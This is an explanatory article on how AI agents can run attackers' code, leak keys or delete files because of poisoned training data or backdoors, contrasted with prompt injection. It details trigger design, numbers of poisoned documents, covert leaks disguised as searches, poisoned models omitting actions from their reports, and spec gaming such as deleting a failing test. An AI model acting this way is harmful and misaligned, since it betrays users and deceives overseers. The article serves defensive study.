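# AI agents that run harmful code, leak data or damage files because of what they learned in training

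## What does it mean for an agent to do harm with no attacker present?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it act. Agents write software, edit files, send messages and run commands on their users' machines. They can also do damage there by running harmful code, sending private data to an outsider or deleting files that the user needed. Sometimes an attacker causes this by feeding the agent hostile instructions while it is working. The damage can also come from something the underlying model learned in training.

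Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent the path to a log folder and asks it to tidy the folder up. The folder holds ordinary logs, and nothing the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, but the agent runs a command that downloads a script from a stranger's server and executes it on the engineer's machine. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced models that behave this way in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They added documents to the training text that linked a certain family of file paths to the download command, then trained the models to act as command-line agents using only clean data. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In that model, the command appeared for 92.7% of test requests that named such a path, with 32 attempts at each request.

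### How an output becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a short description of the local environment and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

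One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the user may read only the final message. Bolin points out that the agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine rather than that message. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that limits file and network access, but tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

When an agent issues a dangerous command as a tool call, the harness runs it unless a restriction or approval step intervenes, whereas a command printed by a chatbot does nothing until a person reads it, believes it and runs it. Someone who reads the agent's log an hour later can learn what happened but cannot take back a password that has already leaked.

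Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most of that training and testing has been on text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over to tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and more pressing wording. They used fixed rules to class tool calls as unsafe, for example if a call requested protected data or left out a required approval. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in plain chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available and the wording was normal. Safety reminders in the instructions narrowed this gap in all five models but did not close it in any of them.

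Those five were older open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current commercial agents. But the gap has also appeared elsewhere. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models tested where the model refused a request in its text reply while carrying it out through tool calls.

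Refusal training protects the engineer with the log folder even less, because the model should accept a request to tidy a folder. The harm comes entirely from how the model carries it out.

### Who can influence what a model learns

A model learns its behaviour over several stages of training, and different people have access to the training material at each stage. The first stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

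| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can influence the material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Vast amounts of text, mostly from the web; the model learns to predict what comes next | Anyone whose writing reaches the collected pages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests with good answers, including examples of tool use | The developer's staff and contractors; publishers of datasets the developer downloads |
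| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with a mark for the better one | The people who compare the answers, and whoever supplies the pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at tasks, with a score for each | Whoever designs the tasks and the scoring |

Pretraining data is hard to guard because there is too much of it for anyone to read. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Some datasets are also distributed as lists of web addresses, so a person who buys one of the listed domains can change what a developer later downloads from it.

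It is less clear how exposed the later stages of training are. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually private and safe, and they gave their imagined attacker no access to it. That assumption was sensible for their experiment because it made the attacker's job harder, but it will not hold for every developer. NIST notes that developers may collect both fine-tuning examples and preference judgments from large numbers of outside participants, who could include an attacker. Some agents also learn from recordings of other agents using live websites, and whoever controls such a site has some influence over what the recordings contain.

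Training often continues after a model's first developer releases it. A company may download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a public dataset and build an agent on the result, trusting whoever supplied the model and whoever supplied the dataset. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security study, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

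### Jailbreaks, injections and backdoors

Two well-known attacks happen at runtime, while a deployed agent is working. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make the model do what its training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. NIST defines prompt injection more broadly, to include attempts by the user, and calls the hidden kind "indirect". Both attacks require hostile text in the model's input when the harm occurs, and there was no such text in the engineer's log folder.

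Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker places material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can also alter them directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the harmful action is called the payload. In the engineer's case, the trigger was the folder's path and the payload was the command to download and run the script.

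Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in this sense as an instruction the model has learned to perform a particular action when a particular phrase appears. Unlike the malware that antivirus software looks for, the backdoor is not a separate program, so scanning the model file for malicious code won't find it, though such a scan can catch other kinds of tampering.

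The trigger determines whether an attacker has to do anything at runtime. NIST's glossary requires a trigger to be rare in the normal operating environment, since a backdoor that fired often would disrupt the model's ordinary work and be noticed. Many experiments therefore use a strange string of characters, which the attacker must then get in front of the agent, for example on a web page. Hu and colleagues tested such a string, but they also tested file paths containing a company's name. These paths are rare elsewhere but common on that company's machines, so the victim's own request can supply the trigger. The glossary's condition therefore needs to be qualified to allow for triggers that are routine for their target. The wording may change, as NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, focused on attacks on agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

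Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. This rate means little without the number of attempts per test. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A backdoor that fires on 3% of single attempts would therefore score about 62% in a test that allows 32. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and that the attacker needs only one success. This describes the attacker's position fairly, but a user who wants to know the risk of one request needs the single-attempt rate.

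### Three classes of risk

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, asked companies and researchers for evidence on the security of agents. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and divided the remaining risks into three classes:

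1. Adversarial attacks at training or inference time (inference is the running of a trained model), through hostile data such as a prompt injection or through data poisoning.
2. Models with intentionally placed backdoors.
3. Uncompromised models whose behaviour nonetheless threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity.

Confidentiality, availability and integrity are standard terms in computer security. An agent harms confidentiality when it sends out a customer list, availability when it deletes a database, and integrity when it alters records without permission. CAISI's examples of how an uncompromised model might come to do such things are the pursuit of misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. For instance, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass could delete the test.

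Harm with no attacker at runtime falls under several classes in this scheme. It includes poisoning from the first class but not prompt injection. It includes backdoors whose triggers occur in ordinary work, but a backdoor that waits for a strange string still needs someone to supply the string. It also includes all harm done by uncompromised models. The classes overlap, because data poisoning is one way to place a backdoor, and NIST has classified poisoning in two ways. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a NIST announcement dated four days after the request, lists poisoned models under insecure models, separately from hostile data that an agent encounters while working. The announcement's classification is more useful here because it separates problems in the model from problems in its surroundings.

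*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

### Three origins of the behaviour

"No attacker at runtime" means that nobody is attacking the agent's inputs while it runs, though an attacker may have acted earlier and may still be active. In the engineer's case, somebody planted the behaviour on purpose, through poisoned data or altered parameters, and then had no need to touch anything the agent read. In the design that Hu and colleagues studied, the payload fetches a script from a server the attacker controls, and the attacker can rewrite the script at any time after the agent goes into use.

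A model could also learn harmful behaviour from malicious material aimed at people, such as the fake download pages and fraudulent installation guides on the web. If such a page enters the pretraining data, the model may learn the bad address or command and repeat it to a user who asked an innocent question. The person who wrote the page did wrong, but did not set out to poison a model or choose a trigger.

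In the remaining case, nobody acts maliciously at any point. Training can reward a habit that looks competent on practice tasks but does damage elsewhere, such as removing anything that blocks a task. An agent with that habit might delete files its user wanted to keep, even though none of its training data was malicious.

A log of the harmful command may look the same in all of these cases, but the command's origin affects how an investigator classifies the incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued by NIST with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The agencies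 treat the effects of a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor as instructed, so the poisoner counts as having directed the download on the engineer's machine. An agent that wipes a folder out of misplaced thoroughness acts uninstructed. Absorbed behaviour fits the definition badly, because a fraudster wrote the harmful instruction but addressed it to people, and may not know that an agent carried it out.

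## How does this threat differ from prompt injection?

Prompt injection and learned behaviour can lead to the same harmful command, but they differ in when someone could have stopped it and what they would have had to inspect.

| | Prompt injection | Behaviour learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An outsider who can write something the agent will read | A poisoner or the publisher of a doctored model; nobody, if the behaviour arose by accident |
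| When | While the agent is working | Before the agent goes into use, perhaps by many months |
| Through which channel | Web pages, emails, documents, tool results | Training data or the model's parameters |
| What the attacker must know about the victim | Roughly what the agent will read and what it can do | Often only common habits, such as where developers keep passwords |
| How long the effect lasts | Usually as long as the hostile text stays in the agent's input | Until someone replaces the model or trains the behaviour out of it |
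| How many users it reaches | Those whose agents read the text | Potentially everyone who runs the model and meets the trigger |
| Who can repair it | The owner of the page, or the developer of the harness | Whoever trains or distributes the model |

An attacker can work through training without inside knowledge of the victim. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a doctored open-weight model and never learns who downloads it. This attacker relies on the common knowledge that agents usually have a command line and that developers usually keep their access keys in the same few places. Hu and colleagues imagine a poisoner who knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of its training data or the software that will surround it. But that poisoner must commit to a text long before the agent exists, whereas someone who plants a prompt injection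 on a web page can notice that it failed and rewrite it the next day.

The row on duration has an exception, because some agents keep a memory between sessions. Such an agent may save hostile text and read it again weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and counted 34 attacks on memory or document stores. In 31 of them, the planted material took effect only when the agent later retrieved it. But these attacks leave the model itself unchanged, and deleting the stored text ends them.

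Both threats also vary in how many people they affect. An injection on a popular page could affect more people than a backdoor triggered only by one company's folders. But each agent has to read the page to be affected, while behaviour learned in training is present wherever people install the model. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, warn that one compromised model or data-collection process could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployments.

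### One leaked key, two causes

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete unused files from a project and update the documentation. A settings file in the project holds an access key for the company's cloud storage. While it works, the agent sends that key to a server that nobody at the company has heard of.

In the web-page case, the agent read an online documentation page containing hidden text that told agents to send any keys they found to that server. In the training case, the page was harmless. The agent sent the key because its model had learned to do so whenever it had a command line.

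The earliest check is a filter on what the agent reads. In the web-page case, there is hostile text for the filter to find, but finding it reliably is hard. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST's request for information, points out that hostile inputs are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, a filter that catches every hostile page and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

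When the harmful behaviour comes from training, even a perfect input filter would let everything through, because the request, the project files and the web page are all harmless. A defender could try to remove the trigger from the input, but *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires knowing what the trigger is. If it is an ordinary file path, the defender can't remove it without taking away something the agent needs to do its job.

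Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's request, and text from a web page should have no authority. This training makes the model more likely to ignore the hidden text on the web page. It can still fail because, as Li and colleagues at Perplexity explain, the model receives all its input as one sequence and relies on training alone to keep the sources separate.

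When harmful behaviour comes from training, there is no low-ranking instruction for the model to disregard, as there is in prompt injection, and a high-ranking instruction against the behaviour may not stop it either. Haryati and Zychlinski built a small model to run a hidden command, and gave it standing instructions to avoid such behaviour, for example by never running a command before answering the user. The model ran the command anyway in all 20 trials. Because they tested only this one model, the result shows that learned behaviour can override instructions, but not that it always will.

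A stricter design, CaMeL, which the Perplexity response describes, has one model write a plan from the user's request alone and a separate model read the untrusted material. Hidden text on a page therefore cannot add a step to the plan. But if the planning model learned in training to leak keys, it can include the harmful step from the start. NIST's request lists instruction hierarchies and designs "with trusted models" among the newer defences for agents, but in the training case the model itself is the untrustworthy component.

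The two cases look alike at the next checkpoint, where software or a person examines each action before the harness carries it out. In both, for example, the agent may be about to send an access key to an unknown server when the user didn't ask it to. Pallakonda and colleagues built a screener that first checks whether a call looks dangerous in itself, then whether the user's request justifies it. Both checks make sense whatever caused the call. But an attacker can still disguise the action. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to send out users' stored details inside what looked like an ordinary search request.

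Log review, which happens after the harm, also differs between the two cases. In the web-page case, if the log includes what the agent read, a reviewer can find the hidden text shortly before the transfer. The company can then report the page and search its other logs for the same text. In the training case, nothing in the log before the transfer explains it. The only trace of Haryati and Zychlinski's attack in the harness's log is a single command at the start of a conversation, and it resembles the routine checks agents make of their surroundings.

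Users can't rely on the agent's own account of its work to reveal a harmful action. At the most predictable output setting, the poisoned models in *SilentCall* never mentioned the extra upload in their replies. The original models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the researchers showed them the same upload and its result, so the poisoned models had learned to leave it out.

Logs can also fail when the input is hostile. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes an add-on for agents that the security company Mitiga published in a public catalogue in February 2026. Once a developer had installed and activated it, the add-on sent out the project's entire codebase and left the audit log empty. Li et al. argue that a reviewer needs a description of the files and connections an add-on should use, because each step may look normal on its own.

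Input filters, instruction ranking and searching a log for a cause therefore all depend on there being a malicious input to find. Screening actions can work without one if it judges each action by its content and destination. Some systems instead restrict actions based on what influenced them. CaMeL, for example, keeps data from untrusted sources away from privileged operations. Such a rule would not stop the transfer in the training case, because no untrusted data influenced it. A rule against sending keys to unknown servers would stop the transfer in both the training case and the injection case.

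### Who supplies the trigger

Some backdoors still need an attacker at runtime. Truong-Le and colleagues record each attack's point of insertion separately from its trigger, which helps to sort backdoors. All 19 backdoor attacks in their review need a trigger, partly because of how they define the category. The table orders triggers by how much the attacker still has to do once the agent is in use.

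| Trigger | Who supplies it | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| A rare string of characters | The attacker, who must get it in front of the agent | Hu and colleagues |
| A topic | The user, by asking about it | Zhang and Pei |
| An ordinary file path | The victim's machine, or a user who names the path | Hu and colleagues |
| A date | The calendar | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| The presence of a command-line tool | The harness | Haryati and Zychlinski |
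| None | Nobody | Work on uncompromised models |

The rare string is a mixed case because the attacker has to succeed both in training and at runtime. The runtime step uses the same channels as prompt injection, so the victim has a suspicious input to look for. But the string is not an instruction. When Hu and colleagues gave it to models they had trained without poison, none produced the harmful command. A filter that looks for instructions would likely miss the string, though a filter for odd characters might catch it. Removing the string from a web page also leaves the backdoor in the model.

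A topic trigger can combine with prompt injection in a different way. Zhang and Pei used triggers made of one to five words that people in a field naturally use together, such as the names of livestreaming programs. A user's ordinary question can therefore set off the first leak without any input from the attacker. The leak is disguised as a search, and the attacker's server answers it with text that steers the conversation towards more private details. This text can also include the trigger words, so that the behaviour recurs on later turns. An input filter may detect the attack, but only after the first leak.

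An attacker who chooses a trigger from further down the table has less to do at runtime but also less control over when the behaviour appears and whom it affects. Testers are more likely to set off the behaviour by accident, but only if they test under the right conditions. For example, testing in a plain chat window will not expose a model that misbehaves only when it has access to a command line, and a model triggered by next year's date will behave well in tests until someone changes the date it sees.

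If the behaviour needs no trigger, ordinary use should eventually reveal it. Attackers who plant a trigger can unintentionally produce a model that also misbehaves without it. When Pallakonda and colleagues trained models on more poisoned examples than clean ones, 20 of the 27 models that learned the behaviour also showed it on more than 2% of requests without the trigger.

### Cases near the boundary

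A prompt injection can become training data when developers train a cheaper model on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent as it uses websites. If hidden text on a page hijacks the teacher, the recording shows the teacher obeying that text, and the cheaper model learns from it. The text is then both a prompt injection against the teacher and data poisoning against the cheaper model.

Boisvert and colleagues asked whether the result was still just prompt injection. Training on the recordings raised the share of tests in which the student obeyed the hidden text from 17% to 100% on one benchmark and from 41% to about 92% on another. These tests included the same hidden text again, so there was still a hostile input at runtime. They show that training can make an agent much easier to hijack, but they don't show that an agent will leak data when it reads nothing hostile.

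Malicious skill files are a separate threat because an agent loads them during a task rather than learning from them in training. A skill is a package of instructions, sample code and scripts for a particular kind of task. Open marketplaces let outsiders publish skills without a mandatory security review. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid harmful operations in the sample code and configuration templates of skill documentation. Coding agents often copy such examples into their own work and run the result, so the documentation did not need to include an instruction to do anything harmful.

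The researchers wrote 81 harmful skills by hand and used a language model to expand them to 1,070. They tested the full set on eight pairings of a coding agent with a model, drawn from four agents and five models. They counted a bypass whenever the agent wrote the harmful code, even if the agent didn't run it. Bypass rates ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%, but the agents ran the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of trials.

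Anthropic's Claude Code agent running the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model was the best-defended pairing. Openly worded instructions never led to execution there, while disguised examples did so only 2.3% of the time. The agent software mattered more for some models than for others. GLM-4.7 ran 2.4% of the harmful examples in Claude Code but 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own refusals.

Some of these figures could be too low, because in two pairings more than 60% of trials ended in technical errors, which the researchers counted as failed attacks. Every test also began with the harmful skill already loaded, so the study does not measure how often a user would acquire one.

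A skill file is runtime input because it contains the harmful code when the harm occurs. A scanner can search the file for that code, and the static analysis in the study caught 90.7% of the attacks. Deleting the skill removes the cause. The researchers' reports to developers led to four confirmed security issues and two fixes in the agents' software.

The case is borderline because the agent copies an example instead of obeying an order, so a filter for hostile instructions may miss it. The same documentation could also become a training threat if it later entered a training dataset, because a model might learn the harmful pattern and reproduce it with no skill installed.

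### Do the same limits make the distinction unimportant?

A security engineer could object that sorting these threats by cause makes little practical difference, because an agent that cannot reach unknown servers cannot send them the access key, whatever made it try. Li and colleagues at Perplexity recommend a last layer of ordinary code, such as a list of permitted tools or a cap on file deletions, that blocks forbidden actions "regardless of what the LLM produces". Hu and colleagues give similar advice for backdoors, since any trigger must eventually lead to a command that software can check.

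The objection is right about running an agent. Someone deploying one next week should set these limits first, and doesn't need to know which threat is more likely to do so. The limits also help when nobody is attacking, because model errors and faulty configuration can leak or damage data too, as the Perplexity response notes.

The two threats need different tests. To test for prompt injection, a tester gives an agent hostile text and counts how often the agent obeys. A backdoored model could pass that test perfectly. Ordinary tests of ability do not help either, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on harmless tasks. The tester has to find the trigger or some other sign of the behaviour, and the methods available depend on the tester's access. Anyone who runs an agent can monitor its tool calls. But one of the checks that Pallakonda and colleagues tried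 involves training a clean model by the suspect model's recipe, which is beyond most users, though a large distributor of models could do it.

The two threats also require different repairs. After an injection, the company can replace the stolen key and start a new session without the hostile text. After a leak caused by a backdoor, a new session runs the same model, which will leak data again when the trigger reappears. More training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoored models still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tests after training on thousands of clean examples. The harness's maker can't patch the underlying fault either, because the harness is working as designed.

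Limiting a model's actions leaves such a model in place, so its users remain exposed to any route to harm that the limits don't cover. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued across all kinds of attack on agents, 247 aim to prevent attacks and 48 to contain damage. Only 14 repair what an attacker has compromised, and 2 support recovery after an incident. These figures describe published work, so companies may have unpublished repair procedures.

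Responsibility is just as hard to settle from the action alone. In a prompt injection, the hostile page has an address and an author, and the victim can ask the harness developer why the agent gave the page so much influence. Learned behaviour could trace back to whoever wrote the poisoned text, whoever published the dataset, or the company that fine-tuned a downloaded model without checking it. It could also have no culprit, and a company whose data leaked may have only a log that fits any of these explanations. In its request, NIST asks what documentation model developers could pass on to the firms that build agents from their models. A record of the training data's sources would at least give investigators a starting point.

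## Can text planted on the web teach a future agent to run an attacker's code?

Planted text can teach a small model to run an attacker's code if enough of it gets into the training data. Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000 documents to create the backdoor triggered by a company's file paths. When they planted only 250, no model they tested produced the attacker's command. Whether an outsider could do the same to a commercial model depends on how the required number of documents grows with model size, and on how much planted text gets past the filters that developers apply to web pages.

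### From poisoned text to a working agent

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, almost all from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the total. *Kerkoporta*, a later study of backdoored coding agents (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), puts that at about 100 million tokens.

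Post-training had three steps, none of which used poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning used an even mix of command-line tasks and general requests, plus a smaller set of safe answers. Preference training then rewarded safe answers over unsafe ones, and reinforcement learning trained the models on 200 command-line tasks that software could score.

This clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first step, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor far more active. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 30.2% of requests containing the path trigger, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%, and the two later steps barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet been trained on the conversation format the tests use. The clean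 examples trained it to answer such requests with commands, which allowed the planted association to affect its answers.

The tests used about 1,000 requests for each trigger, with 32 attempts at each request. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the output contained a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. They searched the text for this command but did not run it. An AI model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands from the path trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string would have worked. Each test was a single request and reply, so the agents never had to carry out a long task.

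The table gives the results after all the training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
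| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The average rate rises with model size for both triggers, but individual runs vary so much that the smallest model's best run with the path trigger had a higher rate than the middle model's worst. The models also learned a general pattern in the paths instead of memorizing a list. None of the paths in the main test appeared in the poisoned documents, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's rate after supervised fine-tuning was 92.0% on those paths and 92.2% on paths that did appear.

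Part of the gap between the path trigger's 92.7% and the rare string's 10.5% may come from the tasks used to test them. The path requests were set-up jobs, in which downloading a script is a plausible step. For the rare string, the researchers chose tasks such as checking files or disk space and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The results also don't show how often the path trigger would work in a request like the engineer's, which was only to tidy a log folder.

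### Reading a success rate over 32 attempts

The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on about half of all attempts with the path trigger and on fewer than one in 50 with the rare string. Even a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 27% chance of producing the command at least once in 32 independent attempts, so the last column of the table matters as much as the one before it.

The attempts were not independent, because the study repeated each request 32 times. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, the command appeared in 4.0% of all attempts. If every request had carried the same 4.0% chance on each attempt, about 73% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 20.0% did, and those requests produced it on about one attempt in five.

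Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt figure of 20.0% as a measure of risk across many users, but different users seldom send the same request 32 times. Someone who drew 32 different requests at random from the test set and tried each once would have had roughly a 73% chance of seeing the command at least once. The 20.0% figure therefore overstates the risk from a single request and understates the risk to a company whose staff make many different requests containing the trigger.

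### Did the poison cause the behaviour?

The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks that contained no trigger. When the researchers removed the rare string from their own test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced it, even when the request contained a trigger. This was almost certain in advance, because the attacker's address was not in their training data, but it confirms that the scoring did not count innocent downloads as the attacker's command.

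For the path trigger, the paper reports no equally close comparison, such as the same set-up requests with a different company's name in the path. The ordinary tasks show that the backdoor stayed inactive in general use, but they don't test whether it would also activate on other companies' machines. If it did, it would harm more people and be easier to discover.

The poisoning did not show in scores on normal work. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they started with the right command on 67.2% of command-line tasks, against 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the reference answer exactly on 11.5%, against 11.9%. Exact matching is a strict test because different commands can do the same job, but these were still weak agents by current standards.

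### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind showed a conversation in which an assistant met the trigger and answered with the command. The other stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. The demonstrations hardly worked, even though they look more like what the agent is later supposed to do. In the largest model, the success rate with the path trigger was 92.7% for the stated rule and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

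The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean post-training easily overwrites because it consists largely of model replies. A stated rule, they suggest, teaches something closer to a fact about the world. Post-training shows the model how to act as an agent but never contradicts the supposed fact, so the model can still draw on it when it chooses a command.

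They did not test this explanation. To do so, they would need to measure whether the models had come to treat the rule as true, for instance by questioning them about it, and check whether that predicted their actions. The two sets of documents differed in variety as well as form, and the demonstrations used different conversation formats from the one the agent later worked in. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

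A filter that removes pasted conversations from training data would catch the po isoned documents that barely worked but miss the prose ones, which did work. Hu and colleagues argue that the prose version gives a filter little to look for. This may be too pessimistic about the attack they ran, because hundreds of thousands of documents on unrelated subjects all pointed to one web address. A developer could search a collection for unfamiliar addresses that recur in download commands. That search would be harder if an attacker needed only a few hundred documents.

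### How many documents would an attacker need?

An attacker who needs a fixed share of the training text must plant more text for each new generation of models. For the model in the estimate cited by NIST, which had 11 trillion training tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, or about 55 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker doesn't need to plant more as the training set grows.

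The best evidence that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents comes from a simpler backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received more clean text, as they would in practice, so the same documents made up a smaller share of the training text. Planting 250 documents worked at every size, and 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text.

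The researchers also halved and doubled the clean text for the two smaller model sizes, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the training data. This may be because more clean text dilutes the poison but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

Gibberish, however, is an easy behaviour to plant, because any nonsense counts as success, and testers can measure it directly after pretraining. A planted command works only if the model reproduces an exact, working address, in a conversation format it learned later, after several rounds of clean training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their models, and they leave open whether agent behaviours would need more documents. In a second experiment, they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean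 text slowly weakened that backdoor.

In some of their smaller experiments, Hu and colleagues planted fewer documents and trained each size of model on a different amount of text, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. The table shows the share of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the training. Each figure comes from a single training run.

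| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | String 0.0%, path 0.0% | String 0.0%, path 0.0% | Path 0.0% |
| 2,500 | String 0.1%, path 0.0% | Path 0.0% | String 1.4% |
| 50,000 | String 0.6% | String 20.8% | String 0.8% |

The row for 250 documents is evidence against the gibberish result carrying over to harmful commands. The other rows are too erratic to support any rule. The same 50,000 documents gave a rate of 20.8% in the middle model and less than 1% in the other two. The middle model's rate was also higher here than in the main experiment, where ten times as many documents in a larger collection gave an average of 4.0%. Chance could explain much of this variation, because each cell is a single run and runs of the main experiment differed several-fold.

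The paper's statement that the attack still works at a 200th of the original dose is based on the 1.4% in the largest model. That is 14 requests out of 1,000, and the command appeared in about 0.07% of single attempts. The same model never produced the command when the researchers removed the trigger, so the effect was probably real. But an attacker would need the trigger to come up more than a thousand times, on average, to succeed once.

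Comparing the studies by number of documents also ignores the documents' length. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The documents stating a rule averaged around 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000. About the same number of poisoned tokens therefore reliably produced gibberish in one study and almost never produced the command in the other. The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from roughly an eighth as much text as the gibberish backdoor used.

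The path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model was by far the most successful combination, but Hu and colleagues report it only for 500,000 documents, where it reached 92.7%, and for 250, where it failed. Nobody has yet published results for the numbers in between, which would be the most informative, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. An attack that needed a few thousand documents would be realistic for one determined person, while one that needed several hundred thousand would take an operation on the scale of a large spam campaign.

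Planting a harmful action could still take a fixed number of poisoned documents, but more than planting gibberish does. In fine-tuning experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 examples planted their harmful tool call. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes training-data poisoning more plausible, but does not by itself prove that so few documents could plant a complex data-leaking behaviour in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

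### Would planted text reach the training data?

Both pretraining studies added their poisoned text directly to the training data. A real attacker would have to get it there through the web. Anthropic, which took part in the gibberish study, regards this as the attacker's main difficulty and notes that someone who could guarantee that a single page was included could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

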